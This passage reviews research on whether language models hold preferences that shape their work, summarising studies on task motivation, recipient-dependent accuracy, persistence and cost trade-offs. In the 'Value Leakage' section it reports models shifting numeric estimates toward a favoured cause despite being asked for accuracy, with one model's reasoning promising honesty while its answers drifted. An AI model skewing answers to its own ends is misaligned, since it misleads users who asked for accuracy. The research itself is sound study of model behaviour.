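The results of an earlier study seem to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models how motivated they were to do various tasks. The models tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher, and also did them better (the ratings had correlations of 0.33 to 0.41 with overall performance). But the tasks differed, and a model may give a low rating to counting to a billion because it expects to do it badly, as noted in the post about Zhou and Ackerman's study. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome.

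### What the null result leaves open

One reader of the post objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. The reply was that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the writing, and that the models' reasoning rarely showed suspicion. This reply is good but incomplete, because a model trained to avoid helping with harm might hold back even if it thought the scenario was invented.

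A second possibility is that training has taught models to work equally well whatever the stakes, since the reward for an essay doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. A model could then have real preferences between outcomes without those preferences affecting how well it writes.

Slama and colleagues raise this possibility to explain their results on task performance. They told five models that correct answers to reading-comprehension questions would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no reliable difference. In the model with the clearest effect, accuracy rose from 88.9 percent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 percent for the most preferred.

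No effect appeared on longer tasks, where the models used tools to research questions or solve security challenges. These tests could easily have missed a small effect, because they covered only 53 research questions and 16 security challenges, with ten recipients and five attempts at each combination.

Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may suppress preferences that would otherwise affect the work, or that the preferences may be shallow associations that never had much influence. The difference matters for safety because suppressed preferences could reappear when a task doesn't look like helping a user. Researchers could test which explanation is right by repeating the experiment on versions of one model with different amounts of helpfulness training.

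Essay quality may also be a poor test of whether preferences guide what a model does. If extra care raises an essay's chance of winning from 10 to 12 percent, it is worth only 2 percent of the value of the outcome, which may not be enough if care has any downside for the model. A model also has no obvious moment when it decides how good an essay to write, whereas an agent whose action fails has to decide whether to try again.

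### Outcomes that do change conduct

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found large effects when a model could determine the outcome by itself. They asked models for accurate estimates of unfamiliar quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend. In some prompts, money would go to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause if it was below, and in others the causes were swapped. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model's estimates should fall on the good side half the time.

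Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates that helped the good cause about 90 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so about 58 percent of the time. In one run with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. The model's estimates fell from 54 million to 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million, while its reasoning repeatedly included promises to answer honestly.

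These models changed their answers to affect an outcome, although the user had asked for accuracy. That is evidence of a motive, but not of utility maximization. One of the largest effects occurred when the only thing at stake was whether the user and a friend had to run 200 metres naked. If skewing a rough estimate has almost no downside for the model, even a slight preference can change its answer, so the experiment can't show whether the model cares more about larger stakes.

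In a smaller experiment, Betley and colleagues measured persistence by telling agents to send Bitcoin to a named recipient with a tool that always failed, and counting the attempts before each agent gave up. In separate conversations, the models rated how much they would like a donation to each recipient. The correlation between ratings and attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about 15 recipients per model, the two lower correlations could be due to chance. As in Zhou and Ackerman's study, the task stayed the same and only the beneficiary changed. The result for Claude suggests that a model's persistence may reveal preferences that its writing doesn't.

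Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried hardest when they could choose the recipient. They made fewer attempts when the user named the same recipients. A utility function that depends only on who gets the money can't explain this difference.

### Weighing costs and probabilities

A maximizer should trade off outcomes consistently. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this in medical cases. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition and, separately, whether it would diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They then estimated how bad the model must consider each kind of mistake for its decisions to make sense.

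If the penalty is 4 for a missed illness, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for deferring, the expected penalties depend on the probability of illness.

| Probability of illness | Cost of diagnosing it | Cost of ruling it out | Cost of deferring | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Rule it out |
| 30% | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.50 | Defer |
| 60% | 0.40 | 2.40 | 0.50 | Diagnose it |

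Yamin and colleagues found that the models' decisions matched such a rule substantially but imperfectly. The costs the models stated when asked fit their decisions much worse than the costs inferred from those decisions. The models also had difficulty adopting costs specified in a prompt.

This study tests maximization more directly than the ranking tests do, because the decisions had to combine probabilities with costs. But some agreement was guaranteed, since the researchers chose the costs to fit the same decisions. A model could also have learned sensible cut-offs from medical text without having preferences about what happens to patients, and no real patient's treatment depended on its answer.

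Some experiments include choices that require the agent to give something up. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent with its own shopping list could pay for everything on another agent's list by giving up at least one of its own items. Claude Opus did so in 45 percent of sessions when the other agent was also Claude Opus, and in 21 percent when it was a different model. Grok never gave to another copy of Grok, but gave to other models in 24 percent of sessions. These agents sometimes accepted a real loss within the task. However, the recipients wrote their own requests, so some requests may have been more persuasive than others, and the difference for Claude Opus is barely statistically significant.

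In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) studied trade-offs over several rounds. In one of their three games, players decide how much to put into a shared fund that benefits everyone, although each player does better by keeping the money. The researchers inferred how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment, and also measured these preferences with 15 standard tests from behavioural economics.

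Preferences measured by the standard tests did not consistently predict how the models played the games. But a utility function and decision rule fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others, so the models behaved with some consistency that the tests did not capture. This is the best evidence here that something like a utility function guides behavior across situations with real trade-offs.

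The models' behavior falls short of full maximization in two ways. Abels and colleagues predicted it better when they allowed for short-sighted planning, repeated moves and random lapses than when they assumed optimal planning, and the inferred weights varied between games. The researchers had also told the models to play characters with particular priorities, so the utility functions partly describe how well a model follows such instructions, not what it would pursue without them.
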